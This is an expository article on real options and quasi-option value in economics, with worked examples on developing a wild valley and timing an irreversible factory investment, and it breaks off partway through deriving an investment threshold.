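# Real options and quasi-option value in irreversible decisions

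## What makes waiting valuable when a decision cannot be undone

Economists use the concepts of real options and quasi-option value to measure the value of keeping a choice open. Both apply when a decision is impossible or very costly to undo and the person making it expects to know more about its consequences later. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment such as building a factory. The word "real" distinguishes it from options on shares and other financial assets. Quasi-option value comes from environmental economics, where the typical decision is whether to develop a natural site. Economists developed the two ideas largely separately from the 1970s onward, but both imply that starting a project today can be a mistake even if its expected benefits exceed its costs.

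Suppose a government can flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam now or wait ten years to decide. Once flooded, the valley cannot be restored. Engineers can predict the dam's earnings fairly well, but nobody can yet predict what the valley is worth, because biologists have surveyed little of it and future demand for wild places is uncertain.

### What the ordinary comparison leaves out

The usual way to judge an irreversible project is by its net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits of acting now minus the expected costs, both discounted to today, compared with never acting. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability, so a valley with an even chance of being worth $100 million or $10 million has an expected value of $55 million. Discounting converts future sums into today's money. At a discount rate *r*,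 an amount *B* due in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, so at 7 percent a year $100 due in ten years is worth about $51 now. Business schools teach students to invest when the present value of the expected cash flows is at least as large as the cost (Pindyck, 1990, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*).

The choice of discount rate can matter a great deal. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) studied a proposal to dam Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They put the present value of the dam at $18.5 million with a discount rate of 8 percent, $13.8 million at 9 percent and $9.9 million at 10 percent.

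The table applies the method to the imaginary valley. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars, discounted to today. The dam's earnings are net of the yearly payments on its construction loan. The two possible findings about the valley are equally likely.

| Choice | First ten years | Afterwards, if the valley proves valuable | Afterwards, if it proves ordinary | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
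| Build now | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Keep the valley for good | 10 | 100 | 10 | 65 |
| Decide in ten years, knowing the valley's worth | 10 | 100 | 60 | 90 |

Building now is worth 80 − 65 = 15 more than never building, so the project passes the NPV test. Yet deciding in ten years is worth 90, because the government can then keep the valley if it proves valuable and build if it does not. The NPV test leaves out this option because it compares only the first two rows. The omission is common. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected values.

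Waiting ten years costs 10, because the dam would earn 20 over the first decade and the wild valley yields only 10. A government that still didn't know the valley's worth at year ten would build, since 60 is more than the valley's expected 55. A government that knew would get either 100 from the valley or 60 from the dam, an average of 80, so the knowledge adds 20. Ben Bernanke, then an economist at Stanford, held that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By this rule, the government should build at once only if the dam would earn more than 30 in the first decade.

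### Four conditions, removed one at a time

Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve trace the economic literature on irreversible investment to three premises: future returns are uncertain, the investor cannot fully recover the money spent, and the investor has some freedom over timing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, adds a fourth condition, an opportunity to learn. Waiting has value as a way of learning only if all four conditions hold.

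Without uncertainty, delay cannot improve the government's decision about the valley. If it already knows that the valley will be worth 100, it should keep it for good, and if it knows the figure is 10, it should build now. Irreversibility still matters under certainty, but a comparison that looks far enough ahead already accounts for it. Fisher and colleagues showed that a planner should sometimes hold back from a development that current benefits favor, if the planner can foresee wanting to undo it fairly soon. At Hells Canyon, they expected the dam's advantage to shrink as other sources of power became cheaper, and the demand for wilderness to grow. On one central set of assumptions, preservation benefits of about $80,000 in the first year would have been enough to match the dam, and they estimated the benefits from fishing and hunting at about $895,000. They advised building "immediately,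 if at all", and on these numbers they advised against building. Their model includes no learning, so their argument did not depend on waiting for information.

If engineers could drain the reservoir after ten years and restore the valley at no cost, building now would earn 20 in the first decade and then an average of 80, the same as waiting would earn after that decade. The total of 100 beats the 90 from waiting. The news would be just as useful as before, but the government could use it whether or not it had built, so the prospect of news would no longer affect today's choice. Mäler and Fisher's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* makes the general point that an analyst can ignore the prospect of better information where reversal is complete and costless.

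Without new information, waiting earns 10 and then 60, a total of 70, which is less than the 80 from building now. The OECD likewise concludes that delay gains nothing when no further inquiry can resolve the ignorance. The information must also be able to change the decision. If a survey could only find that the valley was worth 40 or 10, the government would build after either result, so it should not wait. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reached this result in a more general model of resource use, where better information makes a planner more cautious today only if some possible findings would make past development look excessive and others would not.

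Waiting can be valuable for reasons unrelated to learning. If the price of turbines is certain to fall, building a dam may be worth more in ten years than it is now, even if the government learns nothing more about the valley. Simple option value is economists' term for the value of being able to act later rather than never when there is nothing new to learn in the meantime.

Finally, waiting has value only if the decision can be postponed. If the building license expires this year and the government cannot renew it, only the first two rows of the table remain and the NPV rule gives the right answer. Pindyck mentions a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire, and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. In most cases, delay is possible for a while or at a cost. The shorter the possible delay and the more it costs, the less irreversibility should affect the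 decision.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Between a free reversal and an impossible one lie most real decisions. Suppose engineers could remove the dam in ten years and restore the valley at a cost *R*, again discounted to today. The government would do so only if the valley proved valuable, so building now would be worth 20 + ½(100 − *R*) + ½(60), or 100 − *R*/2. Three ranges follow:

- If *R* is below 20, building now beats waiting.
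- If *R* is between 20 and 40, waiting is better, although a government that had already built would still remove the dam on learning that the valley was valuable.
- If *R* is above 40, removal costs more than it gains, and the dam stays whatever the survey finds.

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive. In the second case, the decision is irreversible in the economic sense even though engineers know how to reverse it. If undoing it is costly but not prohibitively so, the decision is partly irreversible.

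Opinions about whether a project can be undone can change. In 1972 Fisher and colleagues listed a flooded canyon among the things that no restoration program could bring back, and thought restoration more relevant to old coal-mining land. By the 1990s the United States was considering removing two dams to restore the Elwha River in Washington State. High Country News (1995) reported that an environmental impact statement called removal the best way to restore the river's salmon runs, and that an economist estimated the American public would be willing to pay $3.5 billion a year for the restored river. Demolition began in 2011. Restoration may also be incomplete. The OECD points out that a forest that regrows on cleared farmland can look much like the original but differ from it ecologically.

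Business investments are often hard to reverse for more ordinary reasons. A steel plant can make only steel, as Pindyck notes, so when demand for steel falls, the owner can sell it only to other steel companies facing the same poor market. A firm's spending on advertising is of no use to any other firm. Office computers and trucks would suit many buyers, but even new ones resell well below their purchase price, partly because buyers cannot tell a sound used machine from a faulty one (the "lemons" problem). Government bans on selling assets and moving the money abroad also make investments harder to reverse, as do the costs of hiring, training and dismissing workers.

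Flexibility can be defined more exactly. Graham-Tomasi, following earlier work by Jones and Ostroy, calls one position more flexible than another if, for any given cost, the new positions reachable from the first include all those reachable from the second. At the extreme, a decision-maker in a perfectly irreversible position can do nothing to change what happens next. The wild valley is more flexible than the reservoir in this sense because the government can still reach either outcome from the valley.

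Sometimes nobody knows in advance whether a change is reversible. Suppose restoration will turn out to be impossible with probability *p*, and free otherwise. Building now is worth 100 − 20*p*, and waiting becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. For projects of variable size, Mäler and Fisher prove that the best amount of development falls as the probability of irreversibility rises, even if the planner expects no new information about benefits.

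### Where the information comes from

The valley example assumes that the government learns the valley's worth just by waiting ten years. This is realistic for some information, such as next year's copper price, which a firm can learn by watching the market. But learning about an ecosystem usually requires someone to pay for research. If the government postpones the dam without funding a survey, it may face the same odds in year ten and will have lost the dam's early earnings.

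In other cases, the information comes only from taking the irreversible step, or part of it. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil under a wilderness, where finding out how much there is requires some development. The argument for waiting is then weaker, and the need for information can even be a reason to act sooner.

### How economists arrived at the two concepts

Economists studied irreversibility before the terms "real options" and "quasi-option value" existed. In the 1940s, the economist Jacob Marschak argued that liquid assets, which an owner can quickly sell or exchange, are appealing partly because they leave the owner free to respond to new information. Kenneth Arrow studied the opposite case, capital that a firm cannot turn back into money, in *Optimal Capital Policy with Irreversible Investment*, a 1966 technical report for the US Office of Naval Research. The Hells Canyon study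 drew heavily on Arrow's work on this problem.

Two years after that study, Arrow and Fisher brought learning into the environmental literature with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting a project, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the extra value of learning before the second decision, given that the decision-maker does not take the irreversible step in the first period. In the valley example, it is the 20 that knowledge adds.

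The other line of work began in corporate finance. A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a price fixed in advance. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, observed that a firm's growth opportunities have the same structure, because the firm can buy a new asset later and will do so only if the asset then looks worth the price. Myers used the comparison to try to explain why companies borrow less than they could. The phrase "real options" appears in the published version (1977). Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel then derived the best time to invest when a project's value and cost both fluctuate, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought this research together and made it standard in economics.

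The book led environmental economists to ask whether real option value was the same as the quasi-option value they had been studying. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were formally equivalent, but Christian Traeger later showed that they are distinct but precisely related.

### The older "option value"

A third concept, option value, has a confusingly similar name. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod proposed that people may value the continued availability of a park beyond the benefit they expect from visiting it, and Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman developed the idea in 1971. Their option value is the most a person would pay now to guarantee access later, called the option price, minus the person's expected consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is the amount by which a visit is worth more to the person than it costs. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit, and a visit would bring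 a surplus of $40. The expected surplus is $20. If the person would pay $23 today to guarantee access, the option value is $3.

This value depends on risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average. Mäler and Fisher explain that it can also be negative, depending on how the benefit varies with the person's income. A park that someone would enjoy mainly in prosperous years makes their fortunes vary more, so a risk-averse person might pay only $18 for access with an expected surplus of $20. A park that is most useful in lean years works more like insurance.

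Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion; every comparison in the valley example used plain averages. It also cannot be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore information that turns out to be useless. Many writers, including Fisher, call the value of learning simply "option value", so readers of environmental studies have to check which concept an author means.

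## Calculating the value of learning before developing a natural site

A planner can calculate quasi-option value with a model of only two periods, the present and the future. In the present, the planner either develops a valley or preserves it. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the valley now can choose again in the future. Nobody knows yet what the wild valley will be worth by then, and the planner may or may not find out before making the second choice.

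The 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry both use models of this kind. Arrow and Fisher started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probabilities as certain. They showed that the prospect of learning lowers the net benefit of developing now, and they presented quasi-option value as the correction for a planner who overlooks this. Henry named the irreversibility effect, in which a decision-maker who expects to learn more commits less at first than one who expects to learn less. He showed that a planner who takes the common shortcut of replacing uncertain benefits with their expected values will lean toward the irreversible step. Henry preferred the plainer term "option value", which appears in the title of his other paper of that year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

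Michael Hanemann, an economist at Berkeley, later restated both models in clearer notation and worked out what kind of value they contained. He first set this out in a 1982 working paper, *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, which a journal published seven years later. Most later literature uses his notation.

### The formula

Let *d*₁ be 1 if the planner develops the valley in the first period and 0 if not. Let *d*₂ be 1 if the planner develops it in the second period instead. The first-period benefit is *B*₁(*d*₁), and the second-period benefit is *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, θ), where θ is what the planner does not yet know. E[ ] means the expected value of the bracketed quantity, and max{ } means the larger of the amounts in braces.

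Hanemann valued preservation twice, once for a planner who will learn nothing before the second choice and once for a planner who will learn θ:

- Without learning: *V*∗(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}
- With learning: *V̂*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

The two lines differ only in whether averaging over θ comes before or after choosing a use. A planner who will not learn θ has to pick the use with the higher average value, while one who will learn θ can pick the better use for each value of θ and so averages only the better outcomes.

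If the planner develops at once, there is no second choice to improve. The value of developing is *V*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)], with or without learning. Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to preservation:

*V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0) = E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

The first-period benefit cancels, leaving the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation.

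Suppose developing a valley yields 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. Preserving it yields 0 in the first period and, in the second, either 20 with probability 0.4 or 0 with probability 0.6. The example can leave out discounting because second-period benefits can stand for present values, as Fisher and Krutilla (1983) point out in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*.

| First step | Calculation | Expected total |
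|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 1 + 10 | 11 |
| Preserve, and learn nothing | 0 + max{8, 10} | 10 |
| Preserve, and learn the valley's worth | 0 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 | 14 |

In the second row, the planner still doesn't know the valley's worth in the second period. Preserving it would yield 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, so the planner develops it then for 10, having lost the 1 from the first period. In the third row, the planner keeps the valley if it turns out to be worth 20 and develops it otherwise. Preserving the valley in the first period is therefore worth 14 with learning and 10 without, so the quasi-option value is 14 − 10 = 4. This changes the decision from development to preservation, because developing now is worth 11.

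### Why the value cannot be negative

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. If a function *f* is convex (its curve bends upward) and *X* is uncertain, then the average of *f*(*X*) is at least as large as *f* of the average of *X*. Taking the larger of two amounts is a convex operation, so E[max] is never less than max[E].

The example can be drawn as a graph, with the worth of the wild valley in the second period, *v*, on the horizontal axis and the payoff to a planner who knows *v* on the vertical axis. The payoff is max{*v*, 10}, which is flat at 10 until *v* reaches 10 and then rises one for one. The two possible values of *v* give payoffs of 10 and 20. At the average, *v* = 8, a straight line between those two points has a height of 14, while the graph of the payoff has a height of 10. The gap of 4 is the quasi-option value. If both possible values of *v* were on the same side of the bend,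 there would be no gap, because the planner would make the same choice either way.

The bend comes from the planner's freedom to choose, not from risk aversion. Fisher notes that the benefits can also be measured in utility. The planner then maximizes expected utility and may be risk-averse, but the derivation is the same.

### The bias from using expected values

Henry's result follows from the same formulas. A planner who replaces the valley's uncertain worth with its average of 8 calculates the value of developing correctly, because that value does not depend on later choices, but values preservation at 10 instead of 14. This error can only undervalue preservation, so in an all-or-nothing choice it can lead the planner to develop too early but never to preserve by mistake.

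Fisher and Krutilla, following Arrow and Fisher's original presentation, ask what subsidy to preservation would correct the error. The subsidy *S* must make the naive comparison equal to the right one:

[*V*∗(0) + *S*] − *V*(1) = *V̂*(0) − *V*(1)

The solution is the quasi-option value, *S* = *V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0). A tax of the same size on development would have the same effect. In the example, a naive planner with a subsidy of 4 compares 14 with 11 and preserves. A subsidy of 2 would also be enough here, but it would fail if development earned 3 in the first period. The planner would then compare 12 with 13 and develop, although preservation is worth 14.

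The planner can also use the size of the subsidy to decide whether to develop immediately. In the example, development has the higher expected benefit in the second period, so the planner should develop immediately only if development earns more than 4 in the first. If preservation had the higher expected benefit in the second period, development would also have to make up that difference.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, tried the formula on a partly hypothetical case. Searchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial hybrid could save them a great deal, but only if the wild plant's habitat survived long enough for breeders to use the plant. Using a simple model of the US corn market, Fisher and Hanemann put the benefit of the best possible hybrid at $6.82 billion and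 assumed a 25 percent chance of any benefit. They assumed that developing the land would bring a benefit of up to $7 billion, with a 90 percent chance that it would be positive.

The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value was still $328 million, because in some cases the hybrid would turn out to be worth more than the development. A planner should therefore develop only if development brings at least $328 million more than preservation in the first period. This figure illustrates the method and is not an estimate of the habitat's value. The probabilities and the upper limit on development benefits were assumed, and the decision had to be imagined as of 1976, the year before the plant's discovery.

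### A positive value does not always mean waiting

In 1984 the economist Myrick Freeman questioned whether quasi-option value had to be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, *V̂*(0) − *V*(1), which can have either sign. Suppose development earned 5 in the first period instead of 1. Developing now would be worth 15 and preserving 14, so the planner should develop, even though the quasi-option value is still 4. Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that a positive quasi-option value rules out development. In their account, irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

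Fisher and Hanemann did accept another of Freeman's points, that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis and should not be estimated separately and added as an input. If an analyst has already valued preservation at 14 with the later choice included, adding the quasi-option value of 4 would count it twice. The OECD similarly warns against treating quasi-option value as a component of total economic value, the sum of what people gain from using a site and from knowing that it exists.

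### A conditional value of information

Decision theorists already had a measure called the value of information, which is the expected result of the best plan with the information minus that of the best plan without it. In the example, the best plan with learning is to preserve the site, with an expected result of 14, and the best plan without learning is to develop it now, with an expected result of 11. The value of information is therefore 3, while the quasi-option value is 4.

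Hanemann explained that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information. It measures what learning is worth to a planner who will preserve the valley in the first period regardless. The value of information for the whole problem assumes that the planner chooses the best first step both with and without learning. Without learning, this planner would not preserve the valley, so the gain from learning is measured from 11 rather than 10.

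The rows of the table differ only in what development earns in the first period. In the first row, the project costs more than it earns at the start.

| Earned by developing in period one | Best plan without learning | Best plan with learning | Value of information | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Preserve (10) | Preserve (14) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Develop (11) | Preserve (14) | 3 | 4 |
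| 5 | Develop (15) | Develop (15) | 0 | 4 |

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 proof goes through these three cases in general form:

- If the planner preserves either way, the value of information is *V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0), the same as the quasi-option value.
- If the planner preserves only when expecting to learn, the value of information is *V̂*(0) − *V*(1). This is no larger than the quasi-option value, because a planner who develops without learning must find *V*(1) at least as good as *V*∗(0).
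- If the planner develops either way, the information arrives too late to be of use and is worth nothing.

A fourth case, in which the planner preserves the site when not expecting to learn but develops it when expecting to learn, cannot arise, because learning raises the value of preservation and does not change the value of development. The proof therefore makes the value of information a lower bound on the quasi-option value when the choice is all-or-nothing. The abstract of Hanemann (1989) could be read as making it an upper bound, since it describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information. According to the same abstract, some of the conclusions change when a planner can develop part of a site.

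Jon Conrad (1980) had earlier treated the two values as identical. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, traced this to Conrad's numerical example, in which preservation was the best first step with or without learning, as in the first row of the table. When a planner who expects to learn would preserve, the two values differ by what a planner who expected to learn nothing would lose by preserving. Here that loss is 11 − 10 = 1.

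The 4 is the first-period gain that would justify developing at once if information is coming anyway, while the 3 is the most the planner should pay for a survey that would reveal the valley's value. A survey costing 3.5 would leave 10.5, less than the 11 from developing now without one. At the dam site, where the quasi-option value was 20, the government should pay no more than 90 − 80 = 10 for a survey.

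Published definitions do not all produce the 4. They start from the same 14 but subtract different things:

- Karl-Göran Mäler (2002), in a decision tree, subtracts the 8 from keeping the valley for good, which leaves 6. This includes a simple option value of 2 for being able to develop later at all.
- Fisher and Hanemann subtract the 10 from preserving now and choosing later without new information, which leaves 4.
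- The OECD subtracts the larger of developing now (11) and preserving forever (8), which leaves 3. Its baseline of acting now or never is the one used for real option value.

Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the 4 a "quasi-option tax" and the change in net benefits, which is 3 here, the "quasi-option value". Anyone comparing figures from two studies has to check what was subtracted to get each figure.

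### When the information is sometimes wrong

In the example so far, the planner learns the valley's worth with certainty, but real surveys are sometimes wrong. Suppose a survey reports either "valuable" or "ordinary" and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever is true.

Of 100 valleys like this one, 40 would be valuable and 60 ordinary. The survey reports "valuable" for 32 of the 40 and, wrongly, for 12 of the 60. Of the 44 valleys with that report, 32, or 73 percent, are valuable. Their average worth is 14.5, so the planner preserves them. The other 56 include 8 valuable valleys that the survey missed. Their average worth is only 2.9, so the planner develops them. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probability that a valley is valuable after a survey report.

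The 32 valuable valleys that the planner keeps bring in 640, the 12 ordinary ones bring in nothing, and the 56 developed ones bring in 560, for a total of 1,200, or 12 per valley. The quasi-option value has fallen from 4 to 2. Preserving is still worth more than developing now, 12 compared with 11, so the survey is worth paying up to 1 per valley for.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of accuracy gives the following results.

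| Survey is right | Preserve now and use the survey | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0 | 0 | Develop |
| 65% | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Develop |
| 70% | 11 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 12 | 2 | 1 | Preserve |
| 90% | 13 | 3 | 2 | Preserve |
| 100% | 14 | 4 | 3 | Preserve |

A survey that is 60 percent accurate is better than a coin toss but still has no value, because even when it reports "valuable", the valley is worth only 10 on average, no more than development would bring. Between 60 and 70 percent accuracy, the survey would help a planner who had already preserved the valley, but not enough to make up for the lost first-period earnings.

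Mäler proves the general result behind the table using a definition from the statistician David Blackwell and later work by Jacob Marschak and Koichi Miyasawa. Under this definition, one source of information is more informative than another if it leaves every decision-maker at least as well off, whatever their payoffs and available choices. Mäler shows that, in the all-or-nothing problem, a planner who would preserve with the less informative source would also preserve with the more informative one. The proof relies only on the asymmetry already seen in the case of perfect information, where better information can raise the value of preserving but cannot change the value of a valley already developed.

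The survey's two kinds of mistake may differ in how often they occur and how much they matter. Let *m* be the share of valuable valleys that the survey misses and *f* the share of ordinary valleys that it wrongly reports as valuable. If following the survey is the planner's best choice, preserving now is worth 14 − 4*m* − 6*f*. Each mistake lowers the value by 10 when it happens, but *f* has the larger effect because there are more ordinary valleys. If the survey missed half the valuable valleys and made no other errors, preserving now would be worth 12, and waiting would still be worthwhile. If it found every valuable valley but wrongly reported half the ordinary ones as valuable, preserving now would be worth 11, no better than developing at once.

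## Calculating when to make an irreversible investment

A firm deciding whether to build a factory has much the same problem as the planner in the valley. But the firm usually learns by watching prices, and it can often wait as long as it likes, so it has to decide when to build as well as whether to. Pindyck introduces the problem with a factory that makes one widget (an unspecified product) a year.

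### A factory that can wait a year

The factory costs $800, takes no time to build, costs nothing to run and lasts forever. The firm cannot get its money back after building it. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently, to $150 or $50 with equal odds. The interest rate is 10 percent, and the firm can discount at this rate because its investors can diversify the risk away.

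At a 10 percent discount rate, $100 a year forever, starting today, is worth $1,100, of which $1,000 comes from the later payments. The expected price stays at $100, so the factory is worth $1,100. Building it now has an NPV of $300, so the ordinary rule would be to build.

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises. The factory will then be worth 11 × $150 = $1,650, which is $850 more than it costs. The price has a one-half chance of rising and the gain is a year away, so waiting is worth ½ × $850/1.1 = $386. This is $86 more than building now is worth. That $86 is the real option value, the best result when the firm may build now or later minus the best result when it must build now or never.

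Insurance against a fall in the price would not change the decision. If the firm built now and locked in the expected price of $100 on the futures market, it would remove the risk, but the investment would still be worth $300.

The firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, the cost at which building now and waiting are worth the same. If the factory costs *I*, building now is worth 1,100 − *I* and waiting is worth ½ × (1,650 − *I*)/1.1, or about 750 − 0.455*I*. At a cost of $600, for example, building now is worth $500 and waiting is worth $477. News of a low price would still change the firm's decision, because the factory would then be worth only $550, but learning the price first is worth less than the revenue lost by waiting a year.

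### The opportunity as a call option

The right to build the factory works like a call option on a share. The $800 is the exercise price, and the factory is the share, which will be worth either $1,650 or $550 next year. The firm will exercise the option only if the factory is worth $1,650. Building now uses up an option worth $386, so Pindyck counts that amount as part of the cost. The full cost is $800 + $386 = $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth today.

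Because of this likeness, economists can value the opportunity with the methods traders use for financial options. They combine the opportunity with another asset so that the risks cancel, then use the fact that a riskless investment must earn the interest rate. Here the other asset is a short position in widgets. A short seller borrows something and sells it, but must buy it back later, and so gains when the price falls.

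1. Let *F* be the unknown value of the opportunity today. An investor holds the opportunity and sells *n* widgets short at $100 each, so the portfolio is worth *F* − 100*n*.
2. Next year the opportunity will be worth $850 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Subtracting the cost of buying back the widgets leaves 850 − 150*n* or −50*n*. These are equal when *n* is 8.5, and the portfolio is then worth −$425 in both cases.
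3. Whoever lends the widgets wants a 10 percent return, and the expected price next year is no higher than today's. The investor therefore has to pay the lender $10 per widget, or $85.
4. The portfolio starts at *F* − 850, ends at −425 and costs 85 to hold, so its return is 340 − *F*. This must equal 10 percent of the starting value: 340 − *F* = 0.1(*F* − 850). The solution is *F* = $386.

This method gives the same result as before, but it requires a market in widgets, or in other assets whose prices move exactly with the price of widgets. Without such a market, the firm can still value each plan separately and choose the best, as in the first calculation. That calculation is a simple case of dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the last one.

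### Bernanke's rule

According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only if waiting would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. He calculated the information's worth as the probability that the investment will prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The size of the mistake is the amount the firm would then pay to undo the investment.

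At the widget factory, a year's delay loses $100 of revenue, but paying the $800 a year later saves $73 in today's money, so the net cost of delay is $27. If the firm builds now and the price falls, which has a probability of one half, it will own a factory worth $550 that it could have declined to buy for $800. That $250 loss next year is equivalent to $227 today, and half of that, $114, is the expected loss that waiting avoids. Since $114 is more than $27, the firm should wait. The difference is the same $86 as before, apart from rounding.

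Pindyck calculates that the probability of the high price would have to rise above 88 percent before the firm should build at once. At 88 percent, the chance of a mistake is 12 percent, so the expected loss is 12 percent of $227, or about $27, which equals the cost of delay.

A good resale market reduces the loss from a mistaken investment. If the firm could sell the factory next year for more than $740, it would lose less than $60 by selling after a fall in the price, and building now would be the better choice. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) reaches the same result in a more general model, where the option to disinvest later raises the incentive to invest now.

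### Why only bad news counts

Bernanke's rule depends on the probability and severity of bad news, but not on how good the good news might be. The table shows the effect of changing the two possible widget prices, which remain equally likely.

| High price | Low price | Build now | Wait a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $50 | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| $300 | $50 | $1,050 | $1,136 | $86 |
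| $150 | $25 | $175 | $386 | $211 |
| $150 | $75 | $425 | $398 | −$27 |

Doubling the high price more than triples the NPV of building now, but the gain from waiting is still $86. If the price rises, the firm will own the factory from next year whether it built at once or waited, so the revenue from then on is the same and cancels out of the comparison. If the price falls, the firm is left with an unprofitable factory only if it built at once.

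If the low price is $75, the factory is worth $825 even after bad news, so the firm would build either way. Waiting would cost it $27 without any benefit.

Because the size of the good news cancels out of the comparison between investing now and waiting, NPV can be a very poor guide to timing. Raising the high price could give the factory any NPV, however large, and waiting would still be better by $86. Bernanke noted that a firm might be right to defer a project with an enormous NPV while going ahead with one whose NPV is small. The high price does affect what the opportunity is worth, and so what another firm should pay for it. The probability of good news does affect timing, because it determines the probability of bad news.

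In *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, Yishay Maoz (2004) extends this principle from one possible change in price to an endless series of them. Maoz compares investing now with waiting until profits first reach the next higher level. From that moment, both plans yield the same profits. The firm should therefore invest now if the profits it would miss by waiting are worth more than the saving from paying the cost later, or perhaps never. For the original widget factory, the missed profits are worth $350, made up of $100 this year and an even chance of the low-price revenue, which is worth $500 today. Waiting reduces the expected cost from $800 to $364. This saving of $436 exceeds the missed profits, again by $86, so the firm should wait.

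One consequence is that if a government caps a product's price above the level at which firms would invest, the cap makes the investment less valuable but does not change the point at which they should make it. *Real options and the universal bad news principle* extends the idea to continuous time, with investment rules based on the lowest payoffs reached so far.

### When the value never stops changing

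Unlike the widget firm, most firms never reach a date when all their uncertainty is resolved. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel assumed that a firm knows a project's current value but is always uncertain about its future value. The firm can invest at any time for a fixed cost *I*, and no rival can take the opportunity. The solution is an investment threshold, the project value at which investing immediately becomes better than waiting.

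In their model, the project's value *V* follows a geometric Brownian motion:

*dV* = α*V* *dt* + σ*V* *dz*

Here *dV* is the change in value over a very short time *dt*. The first term is steady growth at an expected rate α, and the second is a random shock. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of yearly proportional changes in the project's value. *dz* is √*dt* multiplied by a random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The shocks are independent, so past changes do not help predict future ones. Because some shocks offset others, the spread of outcomes grows with the square root of time. For example, a volatility of 20 percent a year becomes about 40 percent over four years.

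The cost of waiting depends on the payout rate, δ, the yearly return that the firm forgoes by not yet owning the project, as a share of the project's value. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the owner receives the rent and any increase in the building's value, while someone who only has the right to build benefits from the increase but collects no rent. If investors require a total return of μ on projects with this risk, then δ = μ − α. With a payout rate of zero, waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest. With a very high payout rate, the firm in effect chooses between investing now and never investing, so the NPV rule is correct.

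### Deriving the threshold

Let *F*(*V*) be the value of the opportunity when the project is worth *V*. As in the widget example, the first step is to build a riskless portfolio. An investor holds the opportunity and sells short *F*′ units of the project, where *F*′ is the amount by which *F* rises when *V* rises by a dollar. In the widget example, the number sold short was 8.5, the $850 difference in the opportunity's value divided by the $100 difference in price. Here *F*′ changes with *V*, so the investor has to keep adjusting the short position.

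The second step is to find how *F* changes over a short time, using a result called Itô's lemma:

*dF* = *F*′ *dV* + ½*F*″(*dV*)²

In ordinary calculus, the (*dV*)² term is too small to matter. Here the random part of *dV* is proportional to √*dt*, so its square is proportional to *dt* and has to stay: (*dV*)² = σ²*V*² *dt*. *F*″ measures how sharply the graph of *F* bends upward. Because the graph bends upward, fluctuations in *V* raise the average of *F*, by Jensen's inequality.

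The short position cancels *F*′ *dV*, the only random term. The investor also has to pay the project's lender for the payout, δ*VF*′ *dt*, which corresponds to the $85 for the borrowed widgets. What remains is riskless, so it must equal interest at the riskless rate *r* on the value of the portfolio, *F* − *VF*′. Collecting terms gives a differential equation:

½σ²*V*²*F*″ + (*r* − δ)*VF*′ − *rF* = 0

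Many functions satisfy this equation. Three boundary conditions identify the right one, together with the threshold *V*∗:

- ***F*(0) = 0.** A project worth nothing will always be worth nothing under geometric Brownian motion, so the right to invest in it is worthless too.
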